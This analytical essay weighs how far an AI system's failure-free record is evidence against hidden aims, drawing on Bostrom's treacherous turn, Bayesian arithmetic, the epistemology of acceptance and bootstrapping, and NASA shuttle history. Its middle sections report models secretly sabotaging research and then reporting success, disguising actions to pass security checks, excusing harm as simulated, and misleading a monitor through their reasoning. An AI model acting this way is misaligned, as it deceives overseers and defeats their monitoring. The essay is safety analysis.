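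### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then build a much more general system, test it in a sandbox with excellent results and release it, with disastrous consequences. The safety record is accurate and the conclusion is right about vehicles, but it is wrong about the new system, which can work out that cooperating while it is weak will help it achieve its goals when it is strong.

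Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no deception at first. Suppose a system's only aim is to make its sponsor happy. Initially it can do this only by being helpful, so it is helpful. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The system had no hidden plan earlier, so examining it then would not have revealed one.

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) considers when such a turn becomes possible. People sometimes say that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" because they cannot learn from failure. Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first time that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people are safe only if the AI chooses not to try, whereas any earlier attempt would fail. A deployment record from before that time contains no examples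 of an AI choosing not to try when it could succeed, and people won't necessarily know when that time has come.

Carlsmith allows that earlier experience can be useful. Developers might catch a system in a failed attempt and learn from it. Engineers also got the moon landing right the first time by working in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The argument against relying on a good record therefore also needs the premise that an AI system's behaviour when little is at stake is a poor guide to its behaviour when a great deal is at stake.

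The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on how many systems would have to misbehave. Carlsmith distinguishes a takeover by one system from a takeover by several that coordinate, and from a gradual loss of human control as many systems seek power separately. If that gradual loss took years, people would probably see some of the early attempts and have time to respond, so a clean record is better evidence against it than against a sudden takeover by a single system.

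### What a failure-free period is worth

Suppose an observer compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has no hidden aims and never commits the kind of failure in question. Under the second, it has hidden aims and is waiting for a chance to misbehave successfully. Let o be the probability that such a chance arises in a given period, and a the probability that the system takes it and people notice. A period without failure then has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1 − oa under the second, so the Bayes factor against hidden aims is

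1 / (1 − oa)

If o is 0.5 and a is 0.8, one failure-free period has a factor of 1.67, and ten independent periods have a factor of about 165. An observer who starts with a 10% probability of hidden aims ends with less than 0.1%. If o is 0.0001, ten periods have a factor of 1.0008, and her probability stays at almost exactly 10%.

When o is zero, the factor is 1 however long the record is. Even when o is above zero, more use may not strengthen the evidence, because the periods may not be independent. A model that is too weak to defeat its developer's safeguards in January will usually still be too weak in June. If there is only a 1% chance that the model has any real opportunity during the year, a failure-free year has a factor of at most 1.01, whether it includes a thousand conversations or a billion. And if the system could misbehave without anyone noticing, a is small and the record provides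 little evidence even when opportunities are common.

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that humans understand too little to conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude that a system is benevolent because it seems benevolent. Danaher is sympathetic to concerns about AI, but he doubts that any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom even suggests that a system might malfunction in a reassuring way so that its engineers would trust the next one more. If good behaviour and failures fit the hypothesis that a system only seems benevolent equally well, no behaviour can count against it.

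But then no observation of behaviour can count in its favour either. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the observer's probability unchanged, so an observer who had good reasons to think hidden aims unlikely can go on thinking so. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. That confidence presumably draws on what he knows about people in general and about how his friend behaves in smaller matters. General knowledge of that kind is mostly missing for AI systems, so more depends on whether a system's behaviour in smaller matters would reveal hidden aims.

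### Slips by the system and its predecessors

A system with hidden aims might not be able to keep hiding them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016, in a passage quoted in *Treacherous Turn*, that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. If he is right, a system that was faking would sometimes misbehave even when it had nothing to gain. Suppose it visibly misbehaves with probability s each month and never has a real opportunity to act on its aims. A failure-free year then has a factor of 1.85 if s is 5%, but only 1.06 if s is 0.5%.

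Current models seem inconsistent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each model in a simulated AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work 11 times and openly interfered eight times. In one of the secret cases, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well, then confessed when the project leader asked direct questions. A model this erratic is unlikely to conceal a plan for years. However, the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in actual use. Developers also try to make models more consistent, which would make any hidden aims harder to notice.

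Even if a capable system never exposed hidden aims by mistake, its weaker predecessors might have. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects replies to the argument about first tries, including the suggestion that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. Suppose people would have caught an earlier model attempting deception with probability 0.6 if the line of models were developing hidden aims, and would have seen something similar with probability 0.1 if it were not. Seeing no such attempt would then have a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which is more than a very long record provides when o is near zero.

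This evidence gets weaker if developers respond to each attempt by training the next model not to repeat it. A later model that makes no such attempts may have lost the aims or become better at hiding them. The reply also fails for the system that discovers the electrodes, since its predecessors had nothing to hide. The record from 2026 contains slips, including Gemini's sabotage in simulation and the OpenAI long-horizon model that disguised its actions to get past a security check. These slips give some reason to expect people would catch a clumsy schemer, but they also make it more credible that training can produce models that deceive.

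### Opportunities in real use

Deployment gives a model access to real money, passwords and computers, which developers can only imitate in a test. This access raises o, at least for minor misbehaviour, but it may not raise oa by much, because a patient system would not risk exposure for a small gain.

It is also hard to tell how many opportunities a record contains. After the cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Few of the other runs can have combined real internet access with a hacking task that the model could not solve by permitted means. If 10,000 runs met those conditions, the rate was 0.07%, but if only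 20 did, it was 35%. Anthropic later replicated such a case, and says it doesn't know how often the conditions it used arise in deployment.

The incidents themselves gave the models unplanned opportunities to act on any hidden aims. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models reached the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued any goal beyond their task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal their actions. If a model with hidden aims would have had a 30% chance of visibly acting on them, the absence of such behavior multiplies the odds that it has no hidden aims by 1.43. If it would have waited for a better opportunity 98% of the time, the factor is 1.02. Four different models were involved, so each incident is mainly evidence about one of them. Two of the models also described their situation as a simulation, and a model that believed this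 might not have seen an opportunity.

### Whether models behave better when they suspect a test

A developer can give a model any number of apparent opportunities to misbehave in tests, but these are informative only if the model mistakes them for real ones. If a system with hidden aims recognises every test and behaves well in it, passing is no evidence against hidden aims.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside AI companies. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), reports that none of them sabotaged the research unprompted, but that all four, when asked, could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data. By contrast, when OpenAI simulated ordinary conversations, GPT‑5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

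A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and even if it does, it may not change its behaviour. UK AISI also gave the models a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after reasoning about sabotage in the earlier history, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The ability to recognise tests evidently did not stop all of these models from misbehaving in them, but AISI still cannot rule out that this ability explains the absence of unprompted sabotage.

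Lynch and colleagues cite several studies to show that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, including a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research of training intended to prevent scheming. Lynch and colleagues' own results do not show that suspicion improves behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to mean much, and the model may have had suspicions that it did not write down. Still, seven cases of sabotage in 12 runs would be surprising if suspicion reliably made Gemini behave well.

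### When a model thinks the harm is simulated

Anthropic's assessment of its incidents points to the opposite effect, in which a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, the older Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people or companies it encountered were bots or actors.

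The usual worry is that tests make a model look safer than it is, but they could make it look more dangerous if it is more willing to do harm in a simulation. The table compares two imaginary models. The reckless model does harm in 30% of cases in which it believes it is in a simulation, and the deceptive model does harm in 30% of cases in which it believes the situation is real. Neither does harm otherwise. Both believe they are in a simulation in 90% of tests and 5% of comparable real situations.

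| Model | Harm in tests | Harm in comparable real situations |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless in simulations | 27% | 1.5% |
| Deceptive in tests | 3% | 28.5% |

A developer that chose the model with the better test result would release the wrong one. The developer therefore can't correct a model's results just by knowing that it often recognises tests, because the correction could go in either direction.

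The reckless model is safe in use only if it rarely mistakes reality for a simulation. If it made this mistake in 70% of real situations that resembled a hacking exercise, it would do harm in 21% of them. Anthropic suspects that its own training methods may encourage the mistake, because many of its training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Those environments were simulated, but the model may have learned an excuse that it could also use in real situations. A good record with ordinary users, whom the model takes to be real, would be little evidence of how it would behave in security work that looks like an exercise.

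It is also unclear whether a model's stated belief explains its behaviour. In Anthropic's reruns of the original Mythos 5 incident, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. If the belief had been driving the behaviour, the added signs should have made the model go ahead much less often. It may instead have been trying to finish its task and adopted whatever belief allowed it to continue. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had recognised as real.

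### Evidence from inside the model

Examining a model's internals could provide evidence even when o is zero. Suppose a tool would raise an alarm for 60% of models with hidden aims and 20% of models without them. If it raises no alarm, the odds against hidden aims are multiplied by 0.8/0.4, or 2, whether or not the model has ever had a chance to misbehave. To measure these percentages, however, developers would need to test the tool on models whose aims they already knew.

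Anthropic applied two such tools to the Mythos 5 incident. One describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The other measures how closely the internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. It found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the points examined in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

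Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The first tool sometimes invents things, and the second gives only scores for single words. Some descriptions were of the model "building a justification for continuing", which may just refer to an argument it was openly writing. Anthropic got a similar hint by simply asking Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm. The model admitted that it might in 27% of its answers when told they were private and in 13% otherwise, so at least some of its answers depended on who it thought would read them.

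Better tools could make this the most useful supplement to a deployment record, but Carlsmith warns that systems more capable than humans may think in concepts that humans can't understand. And no tool would find a hidden plan in a system that has not yet thought of the electrodes.

### Monitoring as evidence in risk reports

Developers also cite a model's record in use as evidence that it is safe. OpenAI, for example, reported several weeks without a serious circumvention by its long-horizon model. This argument depends on monitors that would have noticed a circumvention if one had occurred, and a model that misleads itself or others can also mislead the monitors.

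Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes monitoring in which Claude Opus 4.8 examines records of a model's work after the work is done, and a second stage filters what it flags. The monitoring is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic tested whether this monitoring would have caught the first three.

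The monitor would probably have missed the worst case, which involved Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. It would have caught Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, but the latter probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A system deliberately hiding its aims would be less likely to write about the harm.

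Anthropic says it will make this monitoring more robust and has meanwhile added another monitor for similar incidents in its internal use. If the earlier monitoring found no sabotage in months of internal use, that would be reasonable evidence against sabotage that a model described openly in its reasoning, but much weaker evidence against sabotage where the model's reasoning concluded that its actions were harmless and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

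## Whether acting on a belief can make it more credible

A developer that releases an AI system is acting on the belief that the system is safe enough. Unlike outsiders, the developer has already seen its own evidence, so its decision may give it no reason to become more confident. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly with other examples, such as old ships, fuel gauges and patients who hope to recover.

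### Belief and acceptance

People often act on propositions they don't believe. A lawyer may build a case on her client's innocence while doubting it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), he described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. Belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, from faint suspicion to certainty, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing.

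On Cohen's account, accepting several propositions commits people to whatever they can deduce from them. Believing the propositions doesn't create the same commitment. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident in each of 100 valves. If she accepts, for planning purposes, that each valve works, she must also accept that they all do. But if the valves fail independently, she should be only 37% confident that they all work. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her plan would greatly overestimate her confidence.

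Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can justify accepting something for one purpose but not for another. For example, a shop manager who is fairly sure that a delivery will arrive on Monday may accept this when she decides who should work that day, but not when she decides how much stock to keep in reserve, even though she is equally confident both times.

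Other philosophers have described similar attitudes in research. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists who accept a theory about electrons commit themselves to working with it, but need only believe that it is right about what people can observe. Will Fleisher calls the attitude of researchers who defend a theory and build their work on it, perhaps without believing it, endorsement. If three rival theories have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, even the most likely one is probably false, but science may still benefit if each has a determined advocate. Julia Staffel writes about transitional attitudes, which people form partway through their reasoning. An accountant who has checked half of a company's books may think for the moment that the company is solvent. A deadline might force her to act on that view while the other half of the books is still unchecked.

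Not everyone thinks acceptance is a distinct state of mind. Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that van Fraassen's and Bratman's notions of it reduce to combinations of simpler elements and are useful only as shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) warns that philosophers define "acceptance" in radically different ways. Even if Paglieri is right, people can plan as if a proposition were true without being as confident in it as their plans suggest.

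This distinction helps when someone seems to have a good reason to believe something against the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who comes home to a suspicious smell. Her teenage son says it is incense, and she knows that their relationship will suffer if she comes to see him as a drug user. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* proposes that in such cases people have reason to accept the proposition rather than to believe it. The parent could then treat her son's explanation as true when she talks to him, while remaining as doubtful as the smell warrants.

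### Why acting adds no support by itself

Let H be the hypothesis that a ship is seaworthy, E everything its owner knows about the ship, and A his decision to send it to sea. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H given E and A) = P(H given E) × P(A given E and H) / P(A given E)

Suppose the decision depends only on E. Once we know what the owner knows, the ship's true condition then makes no further difference to the chance that he sends it, so P(A given E and H) equals P(A given E). The two cancel, which leaves

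P(H given E and A) = P(H given E)

Given the survey report (E), learning that the owner sent the ship to sea (A) doesn't change the probability that it is seaworthy (H). Philosophers say that E screens off A from H. This remains true if the owner's choice also depends on something unrelated to the ship's condition, such as a coin toss or his need for money. Imagine 1,000 ships with identical survey reports, of which 800 are seaworthy. If the owners decide by coin toss and send 500 ships to sea, about 400 of those will be seaworthy, which is still 80%.

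If the owners instead send mostly ships with dry holds, the proportion may be higher. But then the dry hold is the evidence, and an owner who has already looked into the hold learns nothing more about his ship by sending it. Staking his whole fortune on the voyage might show other people how confident he is, but he already knew that.

Acting on a belief, or simply having it, may be worthwhile even if this doesn't make the belief more likely to be true. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that prudence requires people to believe in God even without sufficient evidence. The possible reward would give them a reason to believe, but it would not make God's existence more probable. The question of whether acting on a belief makes it more reasonable could therefore be about either the belief's usefulness or its probability. Only its probability matters for judging whether a ship or an AI system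 is safe.

### When acting does change what one should believe

The equation fails if acting on a belief helps make it true. In his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James gave the example of someone who wonders whether a new acquaintance likes him. If he assumes so, he will be friendly and a friendship may develop, but it probably won't if he waits for proof. James thought it absurd to forbid faith in a fact when that faith can help create the fact.

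The effect may be too small to justify the belief, however. Consider a patient who is more likely to survive an illness if he believes he will. Suppose that his chance of survival is 40% if he has no confidence at all and 50% if he is certain, and that it rises evenly in between. If c is his confidence, his chance is 0.4 + 0.1c. The two are equal only when

c = 0.4 + 0.1c, so c = 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44

If the patient makes himself certain that he will recover, his chance of recovery is 50%, almost six percentage points higher than if he were 44% confident. Making himself certain may be wise, but he will be overconfident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's knowledge that his faith helps might count as evidence that he will recover. In this example, that evidence supports a confidence of 50% at most.

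James thought people were entitled to choose what to believe only when the evidence did not settle the matter, both options were live possibilities for the person choosing, the choice was important, and putting it off amounted to making it. He agreed that people should wait for evidence when they could, as he thought they almost always could in science.

James was replying to the English mathematician William Clifford. Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who worries that his old ship needs an expensive overhaul. He tells himself that it has come through many voyages and storms, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford argues that he would have been just as guilty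 if the ship had arrived safely.

The shipowner's case doesn't satisfy James's conditions, since he could have had the ship inspected, and his faith didn't strengthen the hull. He had some evidence, because a ship that has survived many storms is more likely to be sound than one with an unknown history. But the ship was younger during most of those storms, and he used its record as a reason not to inspect it. A safe arrival would have added slightly to the evidence that the ship was sound, but only after he had sold the tickets.

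Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities, even when they are uncertain, because they can then observe the results and perhaps justify a belief later. Acting can lead to a more credible belief in this way too, but the support comes from the observations, which could also have counted against the belief. James pointed out that a chemist may need enough faith in a hypothesis to spend a year testing it. On Cohen's account, the chemist need only accept the hypothesis for that year, without believing it.

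The chemist has a practical reason not to go further and believe it. Clifford argued that nobody with a strong belief, or even a wish to believe, can investigate a question as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. If he is right, a shipowner who has convinced himself that the ship is safe will also be a worse judge of what happens on the voyage.

People may also learn about their own assessments from their actions. A surveyor who approves 90% of seaworthy ships and 30% of unseaworthy ones might find her signature on an old certificate but remember nothing about the ship. The signature has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of seaworthiness, so if she would otherwise think there was a 50% chance that the ship was seaworthy, she should now think there was a 75% chance. If she then finds her original notes and trusts her present judgement of them, the signature should add no further evidence.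 Similarly, a shipowner who notices that he doesn't want his own daughter to sail may discover doubts he had not admitted to himself.

An organisation can easily count such evidence more than once. If a second board approves a ship because the first did, and a third cites both approvals, all three rest on the first board's survey.

### Certifying a gauge by its own readings

The reasoning is even more circular in a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, which Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* examines in detail. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, though it is. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, so it was right. After doing this on many days, with various readings, she concludes that the gauge is always right.

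Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so a simple version of the theory implies that she is justified in believing each reading, and then in believing that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum shows that it doesn't depend on generalising from many cases. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" its reliability from a single reading.

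Roxanne's readings are no evidence that the gauge works. She compares the gauge with a belief that she took from it, so the two will agree whether it works or not. Each agreement therefore has a Bayes factor of 1, and so do a thousand agreements together. Suppose she instead measures the fuel with an accurate dipstick. A working gauge will always agree with it, but a broken gauge that points at random to one of five possible readings will agree only one time in five. Three independent agreements would then favour a working gauge over a broken one by a factor of 125.

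Titelbaum objects that bootstrapping would permit what he calls a no-lose investigation. In such an investigation, the investigator starts with no justification for believing a proposition. She knows in advance that the investigation will not give her justification for rejecting the proposition, and that it will give her justification for believing the proposition if it is true. Titelbaum traces his objection to an old idea, also found in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, that an investigation can't support a conclusion unless it could have undermined that conclusion.

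In Titelbaum's illustration, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his love affairs, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false, so he knows that he will hear nothing to contradict the rumour. The jester really is a ladies' man and tells true stories, but it would be absurd for the king to think that he now had good evidence for the rumour.

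Some philosophers still defend a limited form of such reasoning, because it is hard to forbid all of it. Stewart Cohen (not the Cohen whose theory of acceptance is discussed above) concluded that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. But if Roxanne needs a reason to trust the gauge before she uses it, she presumably also needs a reason to trust her eyes before she reads the dipstick, and it is unclear where she could get one without using her senses. James Van Cleve argues that any theory immune to bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (2012) criticises both sides. It argues that philosophers who require a prior reason to trust a source demand too much intellectual sophistication from ordinary believers, while reliabilists avoid this only by treating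 bootstrapping as harmless.

Vogel himself questioned whether an investigation must be able to reach either answer. The process by which he knows that he is conscious could never lead him to conclude that he isn't, yet it seems perfectly good. Titelbaum replies that this isn't a no-lose investigation, because Vogel already has justification for the answer whenever he is able to think about the question.

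Titelbaum also considers several ways to rule out no-lose investigations without becoming a sceptic. One is Crispin Wright's view that people are entitled to trust fundamental sources such as perception without evidence. They don't gain this entitlement by using their senses, so they have nothing to bootstrap. Roxanne's gauge is not a fundamental source, so she would need independent evidence that it is reliable.

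Another option is to deny that justification always carries over to whatever follows from one's justified beliefs. Roxanne might need to rule out only a half-empty or empty tank when she wonders how much fuel she has, but she must also rule out a broken gauge when she wonders whether the gauge works. She cannot do that with the gauge's own readings. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley, 2014) defends an approach of this kind.

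One could also hold that people who lack justification for a belief always have justification for thinking that they lack it. Suppose the king knew that he would gain justification for believing the rumour if it were true. If he could then tell at the end of the evening that he had gained none, he could infer that the rumour was false. But he knew beforehand that he could not gain justification for rejecting the rumour that evening. He would therefore have to gain justification for believing it whatever the jester was like. If he could foresee that, he would have had the justification before the jester began, which contradicts the assumption that he started without any.

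These disagreements matter most for sources such as perception, which people can't check without relying on them again. A driver can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick, and an outside auditor can check a safety review. So someone who accepts a little circularity in trusting eyesight doesn't have to accept it when a developer argues that its monitor works because the monitor recorded few failures.

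### How stakes affect what to accept

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

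A simple calculation shows how the threshold moves. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis gains G if it is true and loses L if it is false, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the probability of the hypothesis is p, acting is worthwhile on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss from acting on a hypothesis are equal, any probability above 50% is enough to justify acting. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the probability must exceed 99.9%. A probability of 95% is therefore enough in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence for the hypothesis is equally strong in both.

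Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This seems sensible when the same result will inform many decisions. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to laboratory animals, for example, and no single threshold for acceptance would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that this figure is correct. Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true within science from acting on it for a particular purpose. Whoever is right, accepting a hypothesis at 95% doesn't raise its probability to 100%.

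Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath go further than Rudner. They argue that stakes can affect what a person knows, because someone who knows something must have strong enough grounds to act on it. Suppose a stranger tells a traveller that her train stops at Foxboro. If she hardly cares whether it stops there, she may know that it does. If her career depends on getting to Foxboro, she should probably check with the conductor, and on their view this means she doesn't know.

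Taken literally, this means that acting can create knowledge in a strange way. Once the doors have closed and she can do nothing more about it, her evidence no longer has to be strong enough to justify any risky choice, so she might now know something that she did not know on the platform. Even so, if the chance that the train would stop at Foxboro was 95% when she was on the platform, it is still 95% now.

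Critics of this view think knowledge depends on evidence and truth but not on what is at stake. They say the worried traveller may know where the train stops but should still check, or that worrying has made her less confident. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues tested ordinary people's judgements in several countries and found little sign that stakes affect whether people say someone knows something. This result weakens one argument for the view, but it doesn't refute Fantl and McGrath, who also argue from a principle about how knowledge justifies action.

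### Persisting after a commitment

Even if acting on a belief adds nothing to its probability, people have reason not to reconsider their commitments whenever the evidence changes, because doing so would make many long projects impossible. Suppose a student is 70% confident that her two-year research project can succeed, and that even projects that will succeed go badly in one month out of five. If she gives up after her first bad month, she has only a 0.5% chance of finishing, however good the project is.

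The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of faith that would help this student. On her account, someone with faith in a claim is willing to act on it without first looking for more evidence, and to stay committed if some evidence later counts against it. She argues that this can be rational for someone who already has strong evidence, when more evidence is unlikely to be conclusive and might lead them to abandon something worthwhile. Her argument relies partly on a theory of rational choice that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Refusing free information is harder to justify on more orthodox theories.

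Sarah Paul and Jennifer Morton make a related argument in *Grit* (2019). Evidence about whether a difficult project will succeed can usually be reasonably interpreted in more than one way. They argue that people pursuing such projects may therefore demand more evidence than a detached observer would before lowering their expectations, since otherwise they would give up too easily.

Persistence is not evidence of success in either argument. If a doomed project would have bad months 30% of the time and a successful one 20%, one bad month should lower the student's confidence from 70% to 61%, and three in a row should lower it to 41%. She may still have good reason to carry on, but having already carried on for three months is not one. Grit in Paul and Morton's sense might allow her to lower her estimate more slowly, but not to ignore bad months indefinitely.

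The case for steadfastness is also strongest when success depends on effort and the person who persists bears most of the risk. The student can rescue a struggling project by working harder, and if it fails she mainly loses her own time. The shipowner could not repair his ship through resolve, and his passengers bore the risk if he was wrong.

### Confidence after a decision

People tend to become more confident in a belief after they act on it. In 1968, the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 3.48 among 69 people who were about to place a two-dollar bet and 4.81 among 72 who had just placed one. *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007) quotes a passage in which Robert Cialdini says that nothing about the horses' chances had changed.

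Knox and Inkster attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. A bettor who has doubts about a horse can reduce this discomfort by deciding that it was a good choice. Other explanations are possible. The researchers compared different people before and after betting, and some of those in the queue might have changed their minds before reaching the window, which would leave a more confident group afterwards. A bettor might also treat her final choice as a sign that she had weighed the horses carefully.

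The second explanation is less plausible for games of pure chance, in which players have no skill or private knowledge to discover. For *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (1977), Walker, Arrowood and Younger interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or after they committed to playing such a game. The results strongly supported Knox and Inkster's explanation. In 1991, researchers who questioned 129 racetrack bettors in Charleston, West Virginia, also reported postdecision dissonance.

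These studies measured how people felt within moments of making a small bet. They don't show how long the extra confidence lasts or how large it would be for a committee that had approved a spacecraft launch. Still, if betting a couple of dollars on a horse can make people more confident, a committee's confidence after it approves a launch is poor evidence that the launch is safe. A record of the members' opinions written before they voted would be more useful.

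### Near misses and the space shuttle

A good outcome can raise confidence too far even when it provides some evidence. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. According to *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought managers with near misses deserved promotion more than managers who had made the same decisions and failed.

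In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect later choices. In one, they gave participants data on failures, and only some participants also read a paragraph about near misses. Across the experiments, people who knew of near misses chose riskier options because the danger felt smaller to them.

This could have been reasonable if they had treated the near misses as evidence that failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation but concluded that people felt less danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of its probability. They suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, asking a manager for a revised probability might not reveal that she had become more willing to take risks.

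NASA's experience with the shuttle shows that a series of successes may prove little about safety. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Before Challenger's last flight in 1986, shuttles had flown 24 missions without the loss of a vehicle. The chance of this was 0.99^24, or 79%, if the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if the managers were right that it was 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.27. The loss of Challenger on the next flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate.

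The engineers' estimate, unlike the managers', was in line with the history of other rockets. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They may have been right that crewed rockets get more care, but putting people on board could not by itself make a rocket safer. Feynman also noticed that the officials rejected the statistical record of earlier rockets while appealing to the historical success of crewed flights.

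NASA's certification of the shuttle's engines shows how a standard can follow earlier decisions instead of constraining them. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. For one set of turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had already found cracks. When someone objected that this abandoned the safety factor of two, the reply was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other samples that had run for at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

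NASA made a similar mistake before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of foam insulation had struck the wing during launch. According to a US Department of Energy presentation on the accident's lessons, 111 successful landings, with an average of more than 100 debris strikes per mission, had reinforced NASA's confidence. People came to say that foam couldn't hurt the shuttle. Two shuttle missions before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam had missed the wing but damaged a booster.

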